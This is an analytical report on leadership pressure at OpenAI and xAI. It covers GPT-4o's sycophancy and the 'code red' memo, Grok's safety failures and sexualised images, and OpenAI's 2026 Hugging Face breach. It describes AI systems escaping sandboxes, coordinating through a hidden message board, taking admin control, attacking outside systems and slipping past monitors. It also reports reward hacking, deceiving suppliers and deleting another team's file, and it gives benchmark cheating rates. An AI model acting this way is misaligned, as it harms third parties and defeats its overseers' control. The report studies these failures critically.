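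That reply is reasonable for people who use ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, but less convincing for people who talk to it for hours about their troubles. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. Still, a rising return rate could reflect growing dependence as well as growing usefulness.

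Neither account mentions a launch date that leaders refused to move, so the April update is not a case of release pressure.

OpenAI's decision about which version to restore may have been worse than its decision to launch HH. Launching HH was a mistake, but OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, knowing that it flattered people. The company described GG's behaviour as more balanced, although Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by restoring an earlier version.

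The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for about five days, so it can account for few of the cases at most, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August. OpenAI and some outside experts say it is unclear how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and a newspaper's collection of cases isn't enough to determine that.

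### The "code red" memo

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It flattered users less, and many disliked it. Altman soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. The Information reported that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the launch, partly because users found GPT-5 colder and partly because they had expected a bigger improvement in its abilities.

OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring. In October, Turley declared another, telling staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the messages. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end.

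Platformer reported that Google's Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In November, Google released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on LMArena, the leaderboard involved in the Llama 4 dispute. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red".

The memo's existence is not in doubt. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter who described a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delays to other work. OpenAI executives later discussed the code red openly. Fortune (2025) cites reports that Altman called it "a critical time for ChatGPT" and delayed the company's advertising plans.

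The Wall Street Journal is the only source for the instruction about user feedback. Its article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), quotes Altman asking for "better use of user signals". The blogger Jonathan Low (2025) reproduced a longer text of the article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. In that text, Altman's top priority is a better-performing model, which he wants to achieve through better use of these signals, and he adds that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena".

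Bloomberg reported that Altman did not say exactly which fixes should come first, which is slightly at odds with the Journal's account. The Journal seems more reliable on the wording because it quotes the memo, whereas Bloomberg relied on people's descriptions. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday mentions speed, reliability and personalisation instead of user signals, but it summarises the Journal's reporting and is not a separate source.

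OpenAI did not dispute the quotation in its replies to the Journal. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so it can make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training to stop feedback signals from becoming too powerful.

### Was this training pressure?

Altman told staff to use a particular source of training data for a particular goal. This is a documented claim of pressure from a leader, and it is much more specific than Sergey Brin's complaint about filters at Google, in which he named no training method.

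People who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal anonymously that engineers used a technique known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model to give the kind people preferred. Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but far better than expected on LMArena. Daily users also rose, by what one person called a "wow" bump. According to the anonymous sources, some staff warned that relying too much on this feedback could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using it in later updates.

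Those warnings came well before the memo. There is no report that anyone objected to the instruction in December. By then OpenAI could measure sycophancy and train against it, and some of the staff who had worried about LUPO in 2024 may have thought the new precautions were enough.

"Better use" is also ambiguous. The Journal's reporters took it to mean relying more heavily on users' clicks, but it could equally mean discounting the high ratings that users give to flattering answers. Altman's example makes the reporters' reading more likely, because the quickest way to climb LMArena's ranking is to please its voters.

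The memo is therefore good evidence of training pressure, though there is some doubt about how risky staff thought the method was by December. There is much less evidence that the memo changed the training. OpenAI has not published its reward weights from before or after the memo, and no traceable report gives them. No one has linked a particular harm to the instruction.

### The request to delay GPT-5.2

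OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. According to people familiar with the matter, some employees had asked to delay the release so the company could improve the model, but executives overruled them.

This claim is anonymous, and nobody in the article said that safety tests were unfinished or that the employees wanted more time for them. "Better" could mean safer, but it could also mean faster or more accurate. Staff at any software company often want more time to improve a product. Release pressure concerns planned checks, so this dispute about timing may or may not have been a case of it.

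At the launch of GPT-5.2, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). The company had been building the model for many months. Simo added that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, and that GPT-5.2 improved on nearly every dimension of safety, including emotional reliance.

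OpenAI also said that selected business customers, including Notion and Shopify, had been testing the model for several weeks. If so, a nearly finished version existed before the memo, and Altman's instruction is very unlikely to have shaped its training. Any effects are more likely to appear in the model OpenAI planned for January, which was supposed to have an improved personality.

Simo's answer does not address whether employees asked for a delay. It rules out the memo as the reason for the date, but competition could still have influenced the date, since Turley had already warned staff in October.

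OpenAI still had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT more likeable. ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Information reported that in 2026 OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had recovered, and partly credited the warmer personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep making its models warmer, though a warm model need not be sycophantic.

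### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped its release. OpenAI also said it would add a sycophancy test to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain even small updates publicly.

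OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how engineers scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, which directly penalized flattery. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

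These are large improvements, but GPT-4o was an easy model to beat. A model trained against the same kind of score that later measures its success may also learn to avoid the flattery that the scoring system recognises but keep subtler kinds. The tests with real users are more reassuring, although OpenAI called them preliminary.

OpenAI has also published safety results for some smaller updates, which it had not done for the April 2025 update. In October 2025, it compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on new tests covering emotional reliance and mental health. It did something similar for an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026, adding tests designed for users under 18.

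It is harder to tell whether the blocking rule works, because a launch that OpenAI stopped over its testers' dislike of the model's tone would probably never become public. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from its fans. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model every day, and estimated this at about 100,000 people.

### Flattery in 2026

The largest study published in 2026 helps explain why users' ratings mislead developers. In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 models and a group of people responded to requests for personal advice. The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than the people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because The Decoder reports that people affirmed the user in 39% of cases and that every model's rate was 38 to 55 points higher.

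The researchers also had participants talk to a model about conflicts from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic towards the other person. They still preferred that model and were more eager to use it again, according to Stanford University (2026). A company that trained on these participants' ratings would have rewarded the model that gave them worse advice.

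The study is weaker evidence about current models, because Cheng (2025) released a preprint of it in October 2025, before GPT-5.2 came out. More recent evidence is mixed. In November 2026, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported that research by UNESCO and University College London had found that users could quickly get popular models to abandon established scientific facts, including some about the climate. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University got chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, by disagreeing with them several times. But the University of Cincinnati acknowledges that companies have made substantial changes since that study, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).

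Another team, at Stanford, tracked the known weaknesses of language models over time. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users got worse. However, a TechRadar reporter who informally tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter found it less sycophantic than some users claim (*‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*). OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles emotional reliance among under-18s better than its predecessor did, though that is a related but different problem.

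These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different behaviors. A model can stop calling its users geniuses and still take their side in a quarrel, or give up a correct answer when they insist it is wrong. OpenAI has probably fixed most of the gushing praise that made the April update notorious, but subtler kinds of excessive agreement seem to persist across the industry.

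Flattery in a current version of ChatGPT would therefore be poor evidence that Altman's memo had changed its training. Mistral-7B, a small open model whose developers probably had far fewer user ratings than OpenAI, was the least sycophantic of the 11 models in the Science study, and it still affirmed users about twice as often as people did.

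## xAI: former staff on Grok's training and safety team

Former xAI employees complained that Elon Musk wanted fewer restrictions on the company's model, which is one of the five meanings of "aggressive" training. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and other leading developers, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people privately and in public posts on X, Musk's social network.

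### The Verge's two sources

The best-known quotations come from two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 13 February 2026). One of them, who had left earlier that year, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The same person said the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images.

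The other had left before a reorganisation that month and said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI. This person said Musk "actively is trying to make the model more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. The person also said that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them.

The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) repeated these claims and credited The Verge. Moth's blog post *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them* credited TechCrunch for the "dead org" remark. All this coverage relies on the accounts of the same two people.

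"Unhinged" is also ambiguous. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had described an "Unhinged Mode" among Grok's official features, so Musk may have wanted more of a rude personality that xAI already offered. Or he may have wanted weaker limits on dangerous help, which is a separate change because a chatbot can swear at its users and still refuse to help them build a weapon.

Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety". According to Moth, he contrasted this with "some fake department with no power" that exists to calm outsiders, and said Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets without a safety team. He did not deny that xAI had lost its safety team, and his argument suggests he saw little need for one.

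The comparison with rockets is not very convincing. SpaceX's engineers have every reason to prevent explosions because the company loses the rocket. But when a user has Grok undress a stranger in a photo, the user gets what they asked for and the stranger is harmed.

### Other evidence about what Musk wanted

Earlier that month, the Washington Post had published a longer investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, which drew on documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people said xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI had dozens of people in similar roles. The Post also reported that xAI was now recruiting more safety staff, so "dead" seems somewhat exaggerated, at least by February.

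In January, a source with knowledge of xAI told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had recently complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*). xAI answered CNN with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies." The same people may have spoken to several outlets.

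Ashley St. Clair, one of two critics who have given their names, is the mother of one of Musk's children. She told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for bold and unconcerned about causing offence. She had reasons to be hostile, since she was in a custody dispute with Musk and Grok had generated degrading images of her. But she says she saw the messages herself, and a court could ask for them.

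The other is Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who sued the company in June 2026. Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company then fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)).

Musk's public remarks are consistent with this. He called efforts to stop non-consensual sexual images an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026). Some objections to safeguards are reasonable. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that image safeguards slow a model down and sometimes block harmless requests, and people may reasonably want a chatbot that is less cautious about political opinions. But a ban on undressing real people protects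 those who never consented to the images, and xAI's own usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

Musk fairly clearly wanted fewer restrictions, and the Post has the best evidence that this changed Grok's training. xAI had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two people said this rule had changed by summer 2025. One employee said staff could now label AI-made nude images, and another said their team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. The Post obtained a waiver warning staff that they would be exposed to such content, so part of this account is documented.

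The Post reported that Musk also pushed in meetings for a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. It did not report that engineers rewarded the model for increasing that time. If they did, the effect could have resembled OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings. The Post also verified instructions telling Grok's "companion" characters to keep users engaged. One of them, Ani, was told to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. These instructions were in the system prompt, so xAI could have added them without retraining the model.

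### July 2025: antisemitic posts and a missing system card

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed many of the posts and said it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posts it. The company later apologised and blamed an update to the software around Grok's account on X, not the underlying model. It said outdated instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people, had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours.

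If that is correct, new training did not cause the outburst. But somebody wrote the instructions, and they fit the former employee's account of a push for a more unhinged Grok. Giving the same instructions to other companies' models would help show whether Grok's training had made it unusually likely to respond this way.

A similar problem had occurred earlier, in February 2025, when users noticed that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company had reverted the change. If his account is correct, one employee could alter a live product used by millions without anyone stopping it, which supports the claim that engineers' changes went out with little review.

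xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts, and Nolan (2025) reported that it came without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a missing card doesn't show that the tests were missing. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after the launch.

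Norman Mu, who led a safety team at xAI, later listed the company's first model cards and its first official Risk Management Framework among the team's achievements. A company with "zero safety whatsoever" would not have produced these documents, but they are little help in judging whether anyone could stop a launch.

Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and had been told it was xAI's product, so it looked for what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then changed the model's instructions. The behaviour could well have arisen by accident, though an outsider might have guessed that Musk had ordered it.

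### The sexualised images of January 2026

In late December 2025, users found that they could reply to someone's photo on X and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

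That is the best available estimate, though it depends on which images are counted as sexualised. It works out at roughly 11,000 an hour. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour over one day in early January, according to Moth. A third group, AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from around the turn of the year and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

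Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. His statement is narrower than the accusation, because an image can sexualise a child without showing the child naked.

California's attorney general, the British media regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. Branch (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* that India's government ordered X to review Grok and that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Moth reports that Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines banned the chatbot.

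xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. By mid-January, Grok was also responding differently to paying users' requests, Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*, reported. X then said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever they were illegal, but the Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app.

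Training alone doesn't explain the sudden surge well. A person who worked on the image generator told the Post that requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025, more than half a year before the surge, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. Then in December, xAI built its editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them and everyone could see the results.

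Two people told the Post that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. The evidence that harm followed ignored warnings is stronger here than for GPT-4o or Bard. Musk complained about restrictions on the image generator only weeks before the surge, so a connection between the two is plausible. To establish it, an investigator would need to find out which safeguards staff had proposed and who had rejected or removed them.

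The scandal also brought xAI more users. Average daily downloads of Grok rose by 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December. Publicity probably explains much of the increase, but the growth would still have made it harder to win support inside the company for stricter limits.

### Departures and the race to catch up

Mu, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen, who were each responsible for safety or Grok's behaviour, announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. Moth places their departures in February, the same week two co-founders left, which makes it look as though the safety team left with them. CNN had already reported all three departures in January.

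By 11 February half of xAI's 12 co-founders had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety (Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*). A month later only two remained, and Musk said xAI "wasn't built right" and he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

The departures are weak evidence about safety. Ba and Tony Wu, the two who left that February, did not complain publicly. Musk said some people had to go in a reorganisation to improve "speed of execution". The merger with SpaceX had also given employees valuable shares, which made it easier to leave and start their own companies.

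Musk published a recording of the meeting where he explained the reorganisation, so his wish for speed is documented. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), but he did not ask anyone to skip a test in that remark.

Both of The Verge's sources described xAI as stuck trying to catch up. One said that it worked very fast but never produced a clear advance over OpenAI or Anthropic. The other complained that there was "almost zero risky bet", because xAI would only try things others had already done. That complaint is about research, and a company that is cautious there can still take large risks with its product.

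Being behind could affect how a company trains its models. It might copy rivals' methods because that is quicker than inventing new ones, and aim for high scores on published benchmarks to show it has caught up. If its model is only as good as the others, having fewer restrictions may be one of the few things that set it apart. Frequent new versions also give a small safety team less time to find side effects. This is a plausible account of Grok's development, but neither source attributed a particular training decision to the pressure to catch up.

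### Grok 4.7 and the cheating test

SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it has a new base model and that its reinforcement learning used harder tasks and gave the model longer to work on them. SpaceX says Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of how well models block malicious requests about biology and hacking. If so, the company was putting real work into some restrictions seven months after the "dead org" remark.

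California's SB 53 now also requires large developers to release a report with each new frontier model, so a launch like Grok 4's, which had no report for six weeks, could break the law.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from a reward hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Grok's result appears in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

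| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If the 25 scenarios are treated as a random sample, the standard error of the average (the typical error from the choice of scenarios) could be as high as 0.5 ÷ √25, or 10 percentage points. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash may therefore be about equally bad, but the gap between Grok and Astra is far too large to be due to chance.

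The 50.9% score can't safely be attributed to Musk's attitude to safety, because scores vary widely even within one company. Google's models range from 8% to 62.8%. Grok's longer and harder reinforcement learning is a more direct possible cause, because it gives a model more chances to discover that cheating is rewarded. But rivals also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and they may have been better at closing loopholes in their training tasks. The Verge's sources can't explain the score, because both had left xAI at least seven months before Grok 4.7 came out.

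Grok also looks less unusual in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which describes simulations of each model running a vending machine business for a year. All three deceived their suppliers. Grok concealed duplicate shipments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

SpaceX could narrow down the cause of the cheating by running Gray Swan's scenarios on snapshots of Grok 4.7 from before, during and after reinforcement learning. If cheating rose sharply during that stage, the training tasks would be the likely source. Linking the cheating to a leader would require more evidence, such as a message from an engineer reporting it and a reply telling them to carry on.

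## OpenAI in 2026: staff warnings, the Hugging Face breach and paused training

Some months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about how the company was testing its newest models. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to keep moving. The New York Times described the emails on 29 September, in an article that Business Standard also published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

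### What reporters saw and what the workers said

In messages viewed by reporters, the two employees wrote that they were worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring the models during tests.

According to the article, executives replied that the tests "needed to move forward as quickly as possible" so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The Times does not say how it knows this. It refers to "exchanges" between employees and executives, so its reporters may have seen what both sides said, or they may have relied on employees' accounts of the reply. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes only from the workers, who spoke anonymously.

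If executives did give that answer, it is about as direct as evidence of release pressure gets, because staff raised a specific safety concern and leaders responded with a release date. The nearest parallel is the anonymous account of Mira Murati refusing to move the GPT-4o launch, but here written messages support at least half of the account.

The article doesn't name the executives or the models, and it dates the emails only to "months before" the breach. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, summarises a longer version in Chinese. In it, employees say that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most of the day-to-day security decisions, with little involvement from Sam Altman. That doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply.

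OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri also acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster. In 杨's summary, Pusateri does not deny that executives gave the answer about release dates.

The answer may also have seemed less reckless at the time than it does now. OpenAI ran such tests in sandboxes, which are closed computer systems that keep a model away from the internet and other machines, and it had checked that these worked. An executive who trusted the sandbox could have thought extra monitoring was unnecessary.

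### The warnings between May and July

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI published a technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The two documents describe several earlier chances to stop the models.

By 26 May, models in training had found an unintended way onto the internet. Around the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw a model use the internet without permission and leave messages for other models in a shared software store. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did about it. Axios reported the missed signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

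On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the models were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The models kept using the store heavily for another week, until their use took it offline on 4 July.

The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI opened a security incident, revoked the models' credentials, closed the routes it knew about and brought a rebuilt store online. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, models had reached the internet again through a different route.

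Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that its models were probably the attackers until 20 July, after another internal alert.

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but according to the OpenAI technical report, its existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July. This suggests a failure of communication. Either the finding never reached the leaders or they did not understand what it meant. If they had known that the models were cooperating, they might have been slower to restart the tests.

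### What OpenAI's account leaves out

Neither document cites a launch date, a staff shortage or an order from executives as a cause. They come closest to discussing priorities when they describe monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them mainly on employees' use of coding models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not run them on the evaluations that led to the breach.

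This supports the two employees, who had complained about that kind of gap. It could also mean that OpenAI misjudged where the danger was, which would explain the gap without deadline pressure. Both explanations could be true, since a company in a hurry has more reason to monitor only what it thinks is most dangerous.

OpenAI's document doesn't mention schedules, but this is fairly weak evidence that they played no part. OpenAI describes it as focused on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signs. Outside lawyers also took part in the response, and a company facing lawsuits or official inquiries has little reason to say voluntarily that its managers were rushing.

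In early September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour in future, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

An independent investigation concentrated on the models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. An investigator would look for signs of release pressure in the May sighting, the 27 June decision and the 5 July clean-up, which all came before that period.

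### How training rewarded the wrong behaviour

OpenAI accepts that its training may have contributed. It had trained the main model involved, an internal research prototype, to be persistent and to work with other models, both qualities that customers want. The reinforcement learning also included some tasks that the model could not complete honestly, often because a tool was broken or a file was inaccessible.

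Broken tasks are risky because cheating may be the only way to score on them. In an invented example, a model attempts a broken task 100 times. It fails honestly 98 times, scoring 0, and cheats twice, scoring 1. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt with the average score, which here is 0.02. The cheating attempts are 0.98 above the average and the honest ones are slightly below it, so training reinforces only the cheating. If the task worked and the 100 attempts included 50 honest successes and two cheats, the honest successes would get about 96% of the reinforcement.

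OpenAI gives examples from its own training. It asked one model to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The model found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high score. Another model had to make a social media post show a particular time, although the site had no setting for that. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time directly.

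Attempts to probe the surroundings in this way became more common during one of the training runs that produced the prototype. Staff discovered this after the breach, when they used improved monitors to reread the models' reasoning. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks but cannot easily catch them all in such large training runs.

The hacking test then put the model in a similar position. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that models discussed on their message board. Many of the models already had the right answers by cheating, but they acted as if the scoring program would also check how they had found them, which it did not. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

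This is reward hacking that resulted from training choices, but it is not yet evidence of pressure to train faster, because researchers may have chosen the tasks and the emphasis on persistence themselves. According to 杨, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the company in 2024, told the Times that careless training had left its models inclined to behave dangerously, and that other AI companies were not much better. Kokotajlo left OpenAI well before this training began, so he was speaking as an informed outsider.

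OpenAI's remedy is to score how a model completes a task as well as whether it succeeds, and to reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. If the company had done this earlier, the honest attempts in the example above would have earned some reward, and cheating would have had less of an advantage.

### Would a slower schedule have prevented the breach?

OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a launch date cannot have directly put pressure on work on that model. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial but played a smaller part. If the employees sent their emails in the spring, they may have been writing about tests of an earlier model.

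Release pressure could still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI's teams shared sandboxes and monitoring systems, so putting off improvements to them for the sake of one launch would have left later tests exposed too.

Stopping the run on 27 June would have set OpenAI back very little, because the prototype had no scheduled launch. The on-call staff seem to have misread what they saw, and it is not clear that a later release date would have corrected that. A rule about when to stop a run might have helped, and OpenAI has since written one.

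The restart on 7 July is a better candidate. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering that it had lost control of an important system. If it had waited two weeks, the models could not have attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. But they escaped through unknown flaws in the software store, so waiting would only have postponed the problem unless staff had used the time to look for such flaws. OpenAI did search for them after the breach, with help from its own models.

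Monitoring is the most direct link between the employees' warning and the outcome. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company had improved its monitors with hindsight, and the versions it had in the spring might have missed more. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

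Safeguards matter at least as much as speed in this case. When OpenAI later reran this kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI had left those protections off in the original test to measure the models' full ability. Its sandbox was not good enough for that, but with a good enough sandbox a company can run such tests safely at any speed.

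A schedule that gave staff time to extend monitoring to these tests, as the two employees wanted, might well have prevented the breach, though a slower schedule alone probably would not have. Nobody has shown that the executives' reported answer is why OpenAI hadn't extended the monitoring by July. The full email thread, with dates, would help settle that, as would any record of a plan to monitor evaluations and of who postponed it.

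### The August pause

Immediately after discovering its role in the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It restored limited access fairly quickly, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. By 25 July it had also stopped all work on the prototype.

On 18 August OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the delay to its largest planned run. The reasons were the breach and the early warning about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first, and a significant number of other Astra projects were still waiting.

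The announcement also shifted the burden of proof to those who want to continue when something looks wrong. In June, the evaluation kept running unless somebody made a case for stopping it. Now, if a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued during the pause, so *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) overstates it by describing an "indefinite training halt". Still, Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said in an interview that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused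 AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

The pause is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders would slow training after a serious failure, but weaker evidence about release pressure, because they did not expect it to delay the next launches. Altman wrote on X that the company still expected to ship "great new models soon" and that the pause affected "further-out releases". Astra came out 16 days after the announcement.

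### The second pause

On 20 September, a different internal research model got out of a restricted training environment by finding a gap in the network's filters and using it to send a research question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

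The new monitoring had helped. In July, the models had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, whereas this escape lasted less than three hours after the alert. But it happened after the August pause and the accompanying security work. That is a further reason to doubt that more time alone would have prevented the first breach.

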